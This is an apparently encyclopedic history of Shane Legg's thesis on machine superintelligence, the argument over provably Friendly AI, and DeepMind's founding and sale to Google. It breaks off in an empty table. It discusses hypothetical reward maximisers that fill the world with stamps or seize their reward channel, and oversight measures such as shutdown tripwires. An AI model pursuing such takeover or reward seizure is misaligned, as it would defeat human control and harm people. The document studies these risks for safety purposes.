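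In the chapter, Legg reports that Nick Hay, a doctoral candidate associated with the Singularity Institute, was examining whether AIXI could help people study the safety of intelligent machines. In *Optimal agents*, his undergraduate thesis at the University of Auckland, Hay (2005) had represented what people want as a utility function and measured an agent by how well it satisfied that function. In a talk of the same title, he treated AIXI as a special case in which the agent pursues reward, and argued that reward-based agents "are not what we want".

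Hay also described a hypothetical stamp-collecting machine, in a passage quoted in the Lifeboat Foundation's profile of him. The machine selects whichever output will lead to the most stamps. People ask whether it would be satisfied with 170,000 stamps, or would wonder if there was a better goal. Hay answers that its complete design is known and contains no step at which it considers such questions. Its owner switches it on, and the world ends up filled with stamps. The owner only wanted a large collection, so "power amplifies intention" poorly describes what went wrong.

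Legg probably left out this line of argument deliberately. He had followed the 2003 discussion, he knew of Hay's work, and later in 2008 he wrote in a comment to Yudkowsky that a superintelligence might turn the world into happy faces if that was its goal. He does not explain why he left it out, but he may have wanted an argument that sceptical academics could accept without first accepting a theory about how such a machine would behave.

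Legg's argument from power has the advantage of applying however the machine works. A simulated human brain, for example, would still be powerful even if it had human motives and no single reward to maximise. His argument gives people a reason to study the risk, but no particular reason to expect disaster. The argument from reward covers fewer machines but reaches a stronger conclusion. If it is right, a sufficiently capable reward maximiser will be dangerous even when everyone involved means well.

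The omission matters most in Legg's proposal for artificial evolution. The universal intelligence measure scores agents by the reward they collect, so breeding agents for a high score means selecting for whatever collects reward most effectively. Legg discusses at length whether this would produce intelligence, but does not ask what the selected agents would be trying to do.

He hoped that his introduction to AIXI would encourage more people to work on such questions. Hay's own doctoral thesis, written at Berkeley under Stuart Russell, was instead about how an agent can learn to control its own computations, according to The Org's profile *Nick Hay*. Others took up the idea later. *Using theoretical models to plan for AI safety* presents the study of AIXI-like agents as a form of exploratory engineering, the analysis of machines that the laws of physics allow but nobody can yet build.

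### How readers received the thesis

Legg won a $10,000 prize from the Canadian branch of the Singularity Institute when he completed his doctorate. His speaker biography in Oxford Martin School's *What can the architecture of the brain teach us about artificial intelligence* (2010) and the notice for his 2009 talk in London both call it the "Canadian Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence Prize". Neither gives the reasons for the award, so the prize is not evidence that the institute valued the warning more than the mathematics.

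The prize made at least one reader suspicious. In *Shane Legg's thesis machine superintelligence opinions*, a LessWrong discussion from 2011, a commenter noted that the institute "get a pretty favourable writeup" and that Legg had received its grant, though the commenter approved of the spending. Legg received the award after finishing the thesis, so it cannot have paid for the praise, although he might have hoped for support when he wrote it. The remark about peer review also makes the passage less flattering than the commenter suggested.

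A reader who had found very few opinions of the thesis on LessWrong started the discussion by asking whether it was worth reading. One person thought Legg's separate papers might be enough. Another had found the thesis readable and valued having the ideas in one place. The commenter who mentioned the grant called the material fundamental but said it did not seem to cover "The Wirehead Problem". Nobody discussed the argument that people should start preparing for superintelligence, perhaps because most LessWrong readers already agreed with it.

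They argued instead about whether AIXI was useful. One commenter compared it to STRIPS, an old and very general formalism for automated planning. STRIPS had seemed to reduce intelligence to finding good estimates of the distance to a goal, and AIXI seemed to reduce it to finding the shortest program that fits the data, but in both cases the remaining problem was nearly as hard as the original. Another commenter had read a paper on approximating AIXI and thought the agent in it could never learn that a ball bounces to half the height it fell from, and could only memorise the result for each height.

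Three years after the thesis, readers who shared Legg's concern about superintelligence still disagreed about whether his theory would help with it. Supporters of the theory quoted Legg's report that speakers at a conference had cited him and Hutter so often that by the last day many used only their first names. One supporter considered AIXI the most important mathematical background for work on Friendly AI, and another commenter replied that this intuition was probably wrong.

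Legg's public statements became more dramatic than anything in the chapter. *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's* (Wood, 2009) describes the London talk, which Legg gave to about 50 people on 31 October 2009. The talk had the same title as the thesis, and the last of its 43 slides presented a "Halloween Scenario" for the early 2020s. In a 2011 interview, Legg called AI his number one risk for the century and put the chance that humans would die out within about a year of human-level AI at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%".

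In the closing chapter of his thesis, Legg gives no timetable for superintelligence, does not discuss alignment (the problem of giving machines the right goals) by name, and does not rank the danger against any other. Later readers have sometimes attributed stronger claims to the thesis. One online summary credits it with rigorous reasoning about how fast superintelligence could arrive and why alignment is the hardest problem humanity will ever face.

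## Legg's disagreement with the Singularity Institute over provable safety

In his closing chapter, Legg urged people to prepare for superintelligence but did not explain how. The Singularity Institute planned to prove, before anyone switched a machine on, that it would keep friendly goals. Legg thought this would take too long and rule out too many promising designs. He had also proved limits on what anyone can prove about powerful learning machines.

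### Every predictor has a sequence that defeats it

In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), Legg asked whether a computable predictor could be nearly as simple and general as Solomonoff's. The paper became the fifth chapter of his thesis.

A predictor here is a program that reads the bits so far and guesses the next one. It learns a sequence if, from some point on, all its guesses are right. Legg allowed it unlimited time, memory and data. Even so, every such predictor fails on the kind of sequence Bensinger later described, in which each bit is the opposite of the predictor's guess.

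Take a predictor that guesses whichever bit has been more common so far, and guesses 0 when there is a tie.

| Bits so far | Guess | Actual next bit |
|---|---|---|
| (none) | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 101 | 1 | 0 |
| 1010 | 0 | 1 |

The result is the simple pattern 10101..., yet the predictor gets every bit wrong. A different predictor that first guesses 1 and then always guesses the opposite of the last bit gets every bit of this sequence right. But when the same construction is applied to that predictor, it produces an endless row of 0s, and the predictor gets every bit wrong.

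The defeating sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor. A program that generates it needs only a copy of the predictor and a few instructions, *c* bits long, to flip each guess and feed it back. Suppose a predictor *p* learns every sequence of complexity up to *n*. It cannot learn its own defeating sequence ω, so the complexity of ω must be greater than *n*:

$$n < K(\omega) \le K(p)+c, \qquad\text{so}\qquad K(p) > n-c$$

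If the extra instructions take 50 bits, a predictor that learns every sequence with a complexity of up to 1,000 bits must be more than 950 bits long. Legg's limit applies to predictors that must learn *all* sequences up to a given complexity, so a simple predictor can still learn some very complex ones. For example, a short program that looks for repetition will eventually learn a block of a million random bits that repeats forever.

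Predictors of nearly the minimum length exist. One such predictor runs all programs of up to *n* bits in parallel and follows a program whose output matches the past. Some of these programs stop writing, so the predictor needs the number that will continue forever, or it might wait for output that never comes. That number fits into roughly *n* bits, but because of the halting problem, no general method can calculate it.

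### Why proof runs out

Legg then showed that, beyond some complexity, nobody can prove that any particular predictor is this general. Suppose a program searches all proofs in a formal system that proves only true statements. When it finds a proof that some predictor learns every sequence up to complexity *n*, it prints that predictor and stops.

The search program contains a description of the formal system, some fixed instructions and the number *n*. In binary, 1,000 takes 10 digits and a million takes 20, so the search program grows very slowly as *n* increases. But any predictor it prints must have a complexity of about *n*. If the search succeeded for a large *n*, a short program would have printed a predictor too complex for any short program to print. The search therefore never succeeds for large *n*, so no such proof exists.

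Legg estimated that the limit for reasonable formal systems is around *n* = 1,000, or about 125 typed characters of information. He extended both results to agents that learn from reward, because they have to predict their rewards. He concluded that at some point the development of very general predictors "must become mainly an experimental endeavour", because the necessary theory would be too complex to work with.

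This conclusion goes further than the theorems, because the sequences that cause the difficulty take extraordinarily long to compute. Legg also proved that one short predictor learns every sequence whose *n*th bit some program can produce in fewer than 2ⁿ steps. By the 400th bit, that limit exceeds 10¹²⁰, the physicist Seth Lloyd's estimate of the number of operations the universe has ever performed. In *Adversarial Sequence Prediction*, Hibbard inferred that Legg's short predictor could learn any sequence that our universe can generate, although the predictor itself would need far too much computing time to run in our universe.

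So the chapter contains a simple and extremely general predictor and a proof that it works. Legg accepted that limiting the time needed to generate a sequence makes his original problem trivial. He thought the useful question was what a predictor with limited resources could learn about sequences that are also generated with limited resources. He thought this question would be much harder to analyse, and his theorems do not answer it.

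*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) identifies another obstacle to scaling Solomonoff's theory down. It argues that no computable approximation behaves like the ideal predictor in the long run. Critics object that the theory depends on an arbitrary choice of universal machine, and defenders tend to answer by appealing to the ideal predictor's long-run behaviour. They lose that defence when they switch to a computable approximation.

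### The argument over Friendly AI

Legg applied this kind of reasoning to the Singularity Institute in a blog post of 15 September 2006, "Unprovability of Friendly AI". According to Hibbard, he offered a proof that nobody can prove what an AI will be able to achieve in the physical world. This argument was separate from the theorem about predictors and less solid. Even a later blogger who thought Friendly AI was unprovable conceded that Legg's proof sketch had not worked.

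Yudkowsky replied that he wanted to prove that an AI would keep its friendly intentions as it improved itself, not to prove what it would achieve. He had already taken this position in *Technical definitions of FAI*, a January 2005 message to SL4. The message defines friendliness as an invariant, a property that provably survives every change the AI makes to itself. The AI would check its code against a technical model of its hardware that included the chance of faulty transistors, and no single flipped bit would be allowed to destroy the system. The message leaves open which property to choose.

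In 2010 Yudkowsky described the proposed proof to Goertzel more fully. It would cover only events inside the computer's processor. It would show that the AI tries to maximise a certain goal given its beliefs, and that it preserves this property, including the requirement to preserve it, whenever it modifies itself. Goertzel discussed this in a series of blog posts that ended with *The GOLEM Eats the Chinese Parent* (2010). He called such a machine "internally" Friendly and contrasted it with a "physically" Friendly one, whose effects on the world are good. To show the difference, he imagined aliens who destroy any planet that produces a being with an IQ above 1,000. An internally Friendly AI could cause such an attack even if its goals had no fault.

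Hibbard did not think Yudkowsky's distinction answered Legg, because intentions have to exist in some physical machine, and anyone who can't prove that the AI will control that machine can't prove that its intentions will last. His argument holds for an unconditional proof. But engineers often verify programs on the assumption that the hardware works, and such a proof is useful when the assumption is reasonable. Yudkowsky had planned for random faults, but deliberate interference is harder to model, because a rival who wants to change the AI's goals will look for a case its designers left out.

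### Does Legg's theorem rule out Friendly AI?

Legg's published theorem does not supply the proof that his blog post lacked. The halting problem shows why. No general method can determine whether an arbitrary program will stop, but anyone can prove that a program will stop if all it does is print one word. Similarly, the institute needed only one design, not a method for judging every possible AI, and its researchers could choose that design partly because they could prove things about it.

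The theorem also concerns ability, whereas the institute wanted to prove something about goals. For example, a machine could have an enormous planner that nobody understands, which proposes actions, and a short fixed program that blocks any action not on a list of ten. One can prove that this machine never takes an action outside the list, however complex the planner is and however well or badly it plans.

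But a list of ten actions is not enough for a superintelligence. If the fixed program had to block actions with bad *consequences*, it would need to predict those consequences. To guarantee correct predictions in every computable world up to some complexity, the program would have to be about as complex as those worlds, and if its complexity exceeded Legg's limit, nobody could prove that it worked. His theorem is therefore an obstacle to proving that a machine will have good effects in any world it might encounter, but not to the narrower proof Yudkowsky described.

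The narrower proof also guarantees less. By definition, AIXI maximises its goal given its beliefs, which is why people expected it to seize its reward channel. A proof that an AI will preserve its goal is reassuring only if the goal is good. Goertzel thought preserving a goal was probably not very hard if some parts of the AI stayed fixed. He expected it to be harder to update the goal as the world changed while keeping to the spirit of the original.

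The institute's researchers later found a different logical problem with goal preservation. An agent that acts only when it can prove an action is safe may want to build a successor that follows the same rule. To do so, it has to prove that any action the successor proves safe really is safe. By Löb's theorem, an agent that could prove this for every action could also prove that every action is safe, including the dangerous ones.

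*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, a draft the institute released in 2013, offers partial solutions. They work for some deterministic environments, and the draft includes what it calls a very crude extension to uncertain ones. It leaves open how a self-modifying agent should decide when it has only probabilities, as any real machine does. This gap is a more direct difficulty for the institute's programme than anything Legg proved, because it arises in the proof that Yudkowsky wanted.

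*Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 1* includes a comment, quoted by Karnofsky, in which Dai raised a more practical worry that researchers would prove a design safe and then discover an error in the proof or in their definition of "safe". Dai pointed out that this often happens in cryptography. Karnofsky thought that if the institute activated an AI it believed to be Friendly, the chance of a disastrous outcome would exceed 90%, because even the best team would probably fail to specify the right goal. He admitted having no tight argument for this figure.

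### Hibbard's arms race

Hibbard also used Legg's work to make a point about power in *Adversarial Sequence Prediction*, which describes a game between two programs. A predictor tries to guess the next bit, and an "evader" tries to produce a bit the predictor will not guess. Each sees the other's earlier choices. Hibbard proved that for any computable limit on running time, some predictor eventually beats every evader that stays within the limit, and that the same is true with the roles reversed.

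The winning program does this by simulating all its possible opponents, so it needs far more computing power than they have. The loser can avoid defeat only by making truly random choices, which win half the rounds against anyone. Numbers that merely look random are not enough, because an opponent with sufficient computing power can work out the program that generates them.

Hibbard then tried programs with modest resources. Each kept a table of its opponent's past behaviour, which grew when the program won and shrank when it lost. Over a wide range of settings, one side eventually got all the computing power and kept it, unless the programs made random choices often enough. The experiment is weaker evidence than the theorem, since a rule that takes memory from the loser and gives it to the winner already favours a monopoly.

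Hibbard saw the same kind of contest in financial markets, warfare and politics. He feared that AI would give control to a small group of people rather than take it away from humans altogether. A proof that a machine's goals are stable would not remove this danger, because the goals could be those of the small group. His result also suggests that if the outcome depends mainly on computing power, a better theory of safety will not help a small team with little money stay ahead of a large one.

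### Being careful or being first

Legg raised this difficulty with Yudkowsky in 2008, in the comments on Yudkowsky's post *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*. The post describes how Yudkowsky realised in late 2002 that his early plans for AI would have been disastrous if anyone had carried them out. He had once argued that delay would let less careful projects win. He now thought the only safe rule for someone in his former position was not to proceed until he knew "that the ground is safe".

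Legg understood the Singularity Institute's plan as solving Friendliness first and building a powerful AI afterwards. He objected that people who worked on safety without a concrete design would probably miss important things, and that solving Friendliness would probably take longer than building the first powerful AI. The institute was one small group among many, attempting a harder version of the problem with fewer methods. If someone else built a powerful AI first, the institute's work would be unlikely to affect the future of humanity.

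Yudkowsky answered that safety could not be added to a finished machine as a separate part. He thought the problems of Friendly AI were the problems of AI in general, with the unstable solutions excluded. Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, told Legg there was no point in reaching a bad outcome sooner. Legg replied that if somebody was going to start a superintelligent machine anyway, he would prefer one that would "only probably kill us" to one that almost certainly would. He wanted to make the first powerful AI as safe as possible, whoever built it.

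The disagreement depends on how much safety researchers could achieve by helping whichever team is in the lead, as Legg preferred. Suppose, with invented figures, that the institute has a 5% chance of building the first powerful AI and a 90% chance of making it safe, while anyone else's AI has a 1% chance of being safe. The overall chance of a safe outcome is then 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.01, or about 5.5%. Legg's approach is much better if helping the leading team raises the chance that its machine is safe to 20%, but if it raises the chance only to 2%, the institute's approach is better, even though the institute will probably lose the race.

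Legg and Yudkowsky disagreed mainly about how much safety could be added to an AI project late. In an October 2013 discussion included in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), Yudkowsky saw little hope of making an existing project safe at a late stage and thought it had to be concerned with safety from the beginning. Legg thought early safety work was likely to go wrong because nobody yet knew what the machines would look like.

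### "Funding safe AGI"

Legg proposed an alternative in an August 2009 blog post, "Funding safe AGI". As an outsider, he had the impression that the institute trusted only a centrally coordinated effort to build a provably correct system. He compared this to betting on a single, "highly constrained" horse, and thought it meant "almost certain failure".

Legg suggested a parent organisation that would work like a venture capital firm. It would fund several promising teams, drop those that made no progress and replace them with teams that had new ideas. Meanwhile, it would develop general ideas about safety. Once one team began to make serious progress, the organisation would concentrate on making that team's design as safe as possible.

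Funding several teams improves the odds of success. If each team has a 5% chance and their results are independent, ten teams have about a 40% chance of at least one success. But this also makes a powerful AI more likely, whether or not it is safe. The plan also requires the organisation to recognise serious progress early enough and have the authority to slow the successful team down. Competitors outside the organisation would have no obligation to wait. DeepMind, which Legg co-founded the following year, was a single company with its own research programme, not a parent organisation of this kind.

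In *The Singularity Institute’s Scary Idea* (2010), Goertzel objected to the institute's claim that an advanced AI without a provably Friendly design would probably lead to disaster. He accepted that AI might threaten humanity's existence, but he had found no clear argument that disaster was likely. Legg's own estimate was compatible with a less extreme view. If an AI not proven Friendly has a 5% chance of killing everyone, ordinary engineering precautions might reduce the danger substantially, but if disaster is almost certain, only a very different design will help.

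### The Halloween scenario

In his London talk of 31 October 2009, Legg argued that time was short. As Wood recorded, the final slide made three assumptions about the early 2020s:

- Desktop computers that perform a petaflop (10¹⁵ operations per second) would be widely available.
- Researchers would have powerful algorithms that explained and reproduced "deep belief networks", neural networks whose layers learn increasingly abstract patterns.
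- Scientists would understand fairly well how the brain learns from reward. Legg had asked several researchers in the field, who typically expected this before 2020.

Legg expected that many groups would then be working on AI modelled on the brain. Those with promising results would get access to supercomputers about a thousand times as powerful as desktop machines, and an algorithm that was nearly human-level on a desktop might suddenly become superintelligent when run on one. He also expected there would still be no practical theory of Friendly AI.

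Wood thought it would be very hard to move research effort into Friendly AI, because scientists around the world work independently, and reckless to hope that general AI would simply take longer. One reader of his report suggested that people could probably create Friendly AI only after they understood general AI, by which time it might be too late. This risk was the weak point of Legg's strategy, since he also expected the most useful safety work to come once there was a concrete design.

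### The 2011 forecasts

In a LessWrong contributor's 2011 survey of AI researchers, Legg gave a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050, provided that no global catastrophe interrupted progress. He has told TIME that he first made the 2028 prediction more than two decades ago.

On 31 December 2011 Legg described his forecast as unchanged and gave it as a log-normal distribution with a mean of 2028 and a peak at 2025. This is more confident than his forecast in the interview. If the distribution starts in 2011, it implies a 90% chance by about 2036 instead of 2050. He also expected that within eight years there would be an impressive "proto-AGI" that had learned basic vision, hearing, movement and language and could solve simple new problems.

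The interviewer asked whether people should work out how to make AI provably friendly before they tried to build general AI. Legg called this a "chicken and egg issue". He said researchers could usefully study some theoretical questions, but an abstract analysis would be "very shaky" because they did not agree on what intelligence was or how a human-level machine would work. One reader objected that understanding a set of possible designs is different from building one, and argued that researchers could first verify that a whole family of designs was safe and then look for a good design within it.

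Legg's expectations of a sudden leap were also more moderate than the last slide of his talk might suggest. He thought the people who understood a human-level machine would probably scale it up themselves, and that the machine might improve itself only after that. Further progress could be very fast, or it could be impossible if even the best algorithms gained little from more computing power. He wanted much more money for reducing the risks, but thought the main obstacle was cultural. He also worried that once mainstream researchers took the danger seriously, companies or governments might secretly panic and start an arms race.

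By late 2026 most of these forecasts had reached their dates.

| What Legg expected | His date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Petaflop desktop computers | Early 2020s | On sale by 2025, for low-precision arithmetic |
| Supercomputers a thousand times as fast | Early 2020s | First officially measured in 2022 |
| Powerful algorithms based on deep belief networks | Early 2020s | Deep neural networks succeeded, but mostly with other designs |
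| No practical theory of Friendly AI | Early 2020s | Correct, and there is still none |
| A proto-AGI | End of 2019 | DeepMind's Gato came close in 2022 but did not process sound |
| Human-level AI, 10% chance | 2018 | Did not happen |
| Human-level AI, 50% chance | 2028 | Still open |

Legg predicted the conditions of AI development more accurately than the technology. He expected AI modelled on the brain, but the leading systems learned mainly from huge amounts of human writing. He was right that many groups would compete, that good results would bring access to enormous computing power, and that this would happen without a theory of how to make the machines safe. The sudden leap to superintelligence did not happen in the early 2020s. That human-level AI did not exist in 2018 is hardly evidence against him, since he had given it only a 10% chance.

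His 2028 date now looks much less eccentric than it did in 2011. In September 2026 Google DeepMind described AGI as close when it launched the DeepMind Institute, a forum for debating AGI's consequences. Constantin (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* that the launch included essays by Legg and his co-founder Demis Hassabis. The Taiwanese broadcaster TVBS (2026) reported Legg's warning that AI development must not outrun safety. If the company is right that AGI is close, its developers have reached the stage when, under Legg's 2009 plan, their main task would become making the emerging design safe.

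## How Legg, Hassabis and Suleyman founded DeepMind

Legg proposed in "Funding safe AGI", in August 2009, that one organisation should pay several teams to compete. A year later he was starting a single company with Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist who had designed computer games, and Mustafa Suleyman, who had worked for a charity and in local government. They called it DeepMind and set out to build AGI. Most of their first money came from Peter Thiel, whom they met through the Singularity Institute's conference.

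### Legg's career before 2010

Legg, a New Zealander, wrote his master's thesis at the University of Auckland on Solomonoff induction. He later worked for Webmind, a New York company that Goertzel ran before he started Novamente. Webmind hoped to fund general AI research by selling software for narrower tasks, such as predicting markets, but it ran out of money in 2001. Legg has said that around this time a book by Ray Kurzweil convinced him that human-level AI might be only a few decades away.

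Legg and Goertzel stayed in touch. When Goertzel needed a title for a collection of papers on machines with broad abilities, Legg suggested "artificial general intelligence". Another writer had used the phrase in 1997, but it caught on only after Goertzel adopted it.

Before DeepMind, Legg held several programming jobs at private companies, earned his doctorate at IDSIA and took a postdoctoral position in finance at the University of Lugano, according to NZEDGE's *In the Head of AI Scientist Shane Legg*. He then became a research associate at the Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit at University College London (UCL), where researchers who study learning in brains work beside those who study it in machines. Its director, Peter Dayan, had helped to show that some signals in the brain resemble the error signal in a reinforcement learning algorithm. The unit suited Legg because he expected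 researchers to model AI on the brain.

### Three founders and a company

Hassabis was also at UCL. He had become a chess master at thirteen and the lead programmer of a games company by seventeen, according to a summary of *The Infinity Machine* (2026), Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind. Hodson's *DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 investigation for the magazine *1843*, describes a trip Hassabis made to Japan in the summer of 1997, soon after Deep Blue beat Kasparov. He told a master of board games there that he would one day build a program to beat the best human Go player.

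In 1998 Hassabis founded a games studio, Elixir. Its main project, a political simulation, was too ambitious for the computers of the time, and he closed the studio in April 2005. He then took a doctorate in neuroscience, because he thought he needed to understand the brain before he could work on AGI. One of his papers showed that people with amnesia also have difficulty imagining new experiences.

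Hassabis might have preferred to found the company with David Silver, an old friend from Cambridge who had worked at Elixir. But Silver still felt burned by his time there, according to *Book Review*, an August 2026 blog post that retells Mallaby's history, so Hassabis turned to Legg. Legg had more radical opinions about AI and knew people Hassabis did not, including Kurzweil, Hutter and Yudkowsky. The universal intelligence measure also gave him an exact definition of what they were trying to build.

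Suleyman had known Hassabis since they were young. He had left Oxford without a degree, helped to run a telephone counselling service for young Muslims and worked for the Mayor of London. He was more interested than the other two in present social problems. *Book Review* contrasts Legg, who talked about radical life extension, with Suleyman, who learned from nurses that hospitals needed better pagers. Suleyman later led DeepMind's health division. According to *Book review* on LessWrong, another review of Mallaby's book, he also pressed Google harder than the other founders did for a board to oversee ethics and safety.

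The founders wanted a larger research programme than a university could easily support. Legg had needed four years and a series of Swiss grants to write one thesis, and he then took a post in a different subject. A company could hire many researchers and programmers at once and give them a common goal. Hassabis wanted to combine the drive of a start-up with the talent of the best universities. In Hodson's view, people were attracted by Hassabis's long-term research agenda, which was free from academic pressures. Legg also had a reason to hurry, because he thought there was a 50% chance that human-level AI would arrive by 2028.

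DeepMind's first office was in the attic of a terraced house on Russell Square, across the road from UCL. Hassabis insisted on basing the company in London, although most investors in companies like it were in California. Many early recruits came from Europe, where Google and Facebook competed less for them.

### The 2010 Singularity Summit

Hassabis and Legg both spoke at the Singularity Summit in San Francisco in August 2010. MIRI's *Singularity Summit* lists Legg's talk as "Universal measures of intelligence", the subject of his work with Hutter. Legg also sat on a panel about narrow and general intelligence with Yudkowsky, Goertzel and the psychologist John Tooby. This continued in public an argument that Legg, Yudkowsky and Goertzel had begun on the AGI list. Hutter and Schmidhuber had spoken at the previous year's Summit in New York.

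Hassabis told the audience that researchers had approached AGI from two wrong directions. Some had tried to write down all the rules of thought, but he believed the mind was too subtle for that. Others wanted to copy the brain's physical networks, which he compared to studying the transistors in a computer to find out how Microsoft Excel works. He proposed to imitate the brain's methods of processing information. For example, he cited evidence that the brain replays experiences during sleep and draws general principles from them.

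His second criticism applied to brain simulation, one of the routes in Legg's thesis. Hodson does not mention Hutter's theory in his account of the talk. Hassabis based his case for DeepMind on neuroscience.

A small blue logo on his opening slide read "DeepMind". Hodson calls this the first public reference to the company, which the founders registered that September and officially launched on 15 November 2010. Hodson describes the lecture as an "alibi", because Hassabis had really come to get a minute with Thiel.

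Thiel was an obvious investor to approach. He had helped to found the Summit, and by late 2009 he had given the Singularity Institute more than $100,000, according to Forbes' *The Transhumanists* (2009). But he was less worried about superintelligence than the people he was funding were. At the 2009 Summit he said his greatest fear was that the Singularity would take too long to arrive, not that robots would rise up. He thought the world needed new technology to avoid economic decline. A donor with that view could reasonably fund both research on Friendly AI and a company that built AGI.

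Karnofsky, another visitor, had the opposite reaction to the institute. In GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010), he announced that he would attend that year. He wrote that AI carried enormous risks and benefits, and that it was a shame so many people laughed at the subject, but he did not think the institute was a strong choice for donors. In the comments he said he preferred projects that expected visible results within a few years, because these were more open to reality checks. A start-up meets that standard more easily than a charity that studies machines that don't exist yet, because its investors can see what it produces and will stop funding it if they are disappointed.

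### Who introduced the founders to Thiel

Accounts differ on how Legg and Hassabis met Thiel. *Book Review* retells Mallaby's version, in which Legg brought Hassabis to the Summit and introduced him to Yudkowsky, who introduced them both to Thiel. Hodson does not mention Yudkowsky. He writes that Hassabis had spent a year trying to get invited to speak, which would mean the search for money began around the summer of 2009.

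By his own account, Hassabis expected everyone else to pitch a company to Thiel, so at a party connected with the Summit he talked about chess instead. He suggested that the game is interesting largely because the bishop and the knight are worth about the same but move very differently. Thiel, a strong player, was intrigued and invited him back to present the company. Hassabis has also said he wanted a backer contrarian enough to ignore the professors who would call the project hopeless.

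These versions can both be true, since one person can arrange an introduction and another can make it succeed. Mallaby's version is probably the best evidence for Yudkowsky's role, because Mallaby interviewed Hassabis, who refused to speak to Hodson. Neither version shows that Yudkowsky recommended the investment or saw a business plan.

According to Shortform's (2026) summary of an interview with Mallaby, Luke Nosek, a partner at Thiel's firm, Founders Fund, also championed DeepMind when most investors considered AI a dead end. Thiel encouraged his partners to act on such convictions. If this is right, Nosek did much of the persuading, although the founders met Thiel through the institute's circle.

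### The investors

DeepMind initially raised £2 million, and Hodson attributes £1.4 million of it to Thiel. That amount was roughly twenty times what Forbes had reported him giving to the institute, although his gifts to the institute later grew.

Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped create Skype, also donated to the institute and invested in DeepMind. He took no part in DeepMind's first funding round. His fund invested in the second and third, and ended up with about 1% of the company, a share worth some $6 million at the price Google later paid. Accounts that name him beside Thiel can suggest that the two of them paid for DeepMind's founding, and he corrected one of these himself in *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*.

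Tallinn explained his thinking about such companies in a phone call and emails with Karnofsky in May 2011 (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011). He put the chance that people would die in an AGI disaster in double digits. He wanted the institute to develop practical tools, such as "tripwires" that would shut down an AGI if its behaviour departed from what its makers expected. But he also thought the world needed many more research groups that cared about safety, commercial or not, and he knew of only two to five. He expected important insights to come from neuroscientists and AGI start-ups, and DeepMind was a start-up led by a neuroscientist.

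He said that selling products along the way was an obvious tactic for a commercial AGI company. DeepMind's founders planned to do this by designing games to pay for the company's research. An early LessWrong discussion, *Create a Direct Friendly AGI Investment Vehicle*, describes DeepMind as working first on AI for social games. Webmind had failed with a similar approach, but DeepMind never had to depend on product sales because investors and then Google covered its costs.

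According to the LessWrong review of Mallaby's book, Thiel had liked DeepMind in 2010 partly because so few other people did. By late 2012 he would invest no more because he thought AI had become too expensive and too mainstream. The reviewer found the second reason bizarre, but a neural network from Geoffrey Hinton's laboratory in Toronto had just won an image recognition contest by a wide margin, and large companies were beginning to compete for people who could build such networks.

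### What the founders said about the danger

When Legg called AI his number one risk for the century in a 2011 interview, he had already co-founded a company that was trying to build it. He saw no inconsistency in this, because he expected someone to build a powerful AI anyway.

Suleyman has since said that their original business plan promised to build AGI safely and ethically. The company's better-known mission statement, to "solve intelligence" and then use it to solve everything else, doesn't mention safety. Investors may not have needed to hear much about it. The man who proposed an investment vehicle wanted to put his savings into safe AGI, with the Singularity Institute rating the safety of each design. Someone pointed out in reply that Thiel knew about the issue and had invested in both DeepMind and a rival, Vicarious. This person assumed that the founders' pitches had contained something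 more than a promise that the AI would be friendly, but could only speculate about what.

Hassabis had a different idea of safety. Mallaby writes that Hassabis "was never part of the Singularity crowd" but shared its assumption that a "singleton", one project far ahead of all others, offered the best chance of safe AI because it could take its time over the last and most dangerous steps. Hassabis imagined gathering an elite group of scientists to work on nothing else in a secluded research centre, something like the Manhattan Project.

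The institute had hoped to be that project itself, though DeepMind was much better placed to succeed. But the plan depended on nobody else joining the race, and every success DeepMind announced gave others a reason to join. A laboratory can delay a release by a year and keep its lead if its nearest rival is five years behind, but not if the rival is three months behind.

### The sale to Google

By 2013 Hassabis was spending about half his time in California looking for money, according to *Book Review*. Hodson writes that DeepMind did not need to sell, because it had plenty of cash and a plan to earn more from games. These accounts can both be true if DeepMind had enough money for the present but needed more to compete with Google and Facebook for researchers. Its later spending suggests that it would not have lasted long alone. In 2017 it lost £282 million, about 140 times what it had raised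 in its first round.

Google learned about DeepMind partly through Elon Musk, a friend of Thiel's who held a small stake and boasted about the company to Larry Page, one of Google's founders. Musk then tried to buy DeepMind himself. Facebook offered more money than Google, but Hassabis turned it down after talking to Mark Zuckerberg, who did not seem to see that AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing. The LessWrong reviewer concludes that Hassabis chose Google mainly because it could credibly promise enough computing power.

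Google bought DeepMind in January 2014. Hodson says it paid $600 million, while other reports range from $400 million to $650 million. He says Thiel and other early investors made a 5,000% return, which would have turned Thiel's £1.4 million into about £71 million.

The founders had bargained over control as well as price. Before the sale, the two companies signed the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which Hodson learned of from a person familiar with the deal. The agreement gave an Ethics Board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, "whenever it may be created", so that Google could not take it over on its own. A second source told Hodson that all three founders sat on the board. Hassabis also said publicly in 2015 that Google had agreed not to use DeepMind's technology for military or intelligence purposes.

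These were remarkable terms for a company with no product. They addressed the danger that Hibbard had stressed in 2003, that a large owner would choose profit or military power as a machine's goal. They did less about the danger that Dai and Yudkowsky had described, because a board that controls a machine's use can at most refuse to let anyone switch it on, and cannot prevent the machine from pursuing the wrong goal.

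### What became of the conditions

In 2015, Musk and Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, attended an oversight meeting at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, where they heard DeepMind's plans. Later that year both backed a new rival, OpenAI, and Hassabis felt that they had used what they heard to double-cross him. The researcher Andreas Kirsch, quoted in *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, says there was a single informal meeting, after which the companies effectively abandoned the board. *Book Review* calls the whole oversight plan "a complete failure".

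In 2019, however, Hodson's sources still described the Ethics Board as a body with solid legal backing. The accounts may concern two groups, a panel of outside advisers that met once and a body that existed to take control of a future AGI. Neither company has published the contract, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of it still binds Google.

The main steps since then all reduced the company's independence or the limits on how Google uses its work.

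| Year | Event |
|---|---|
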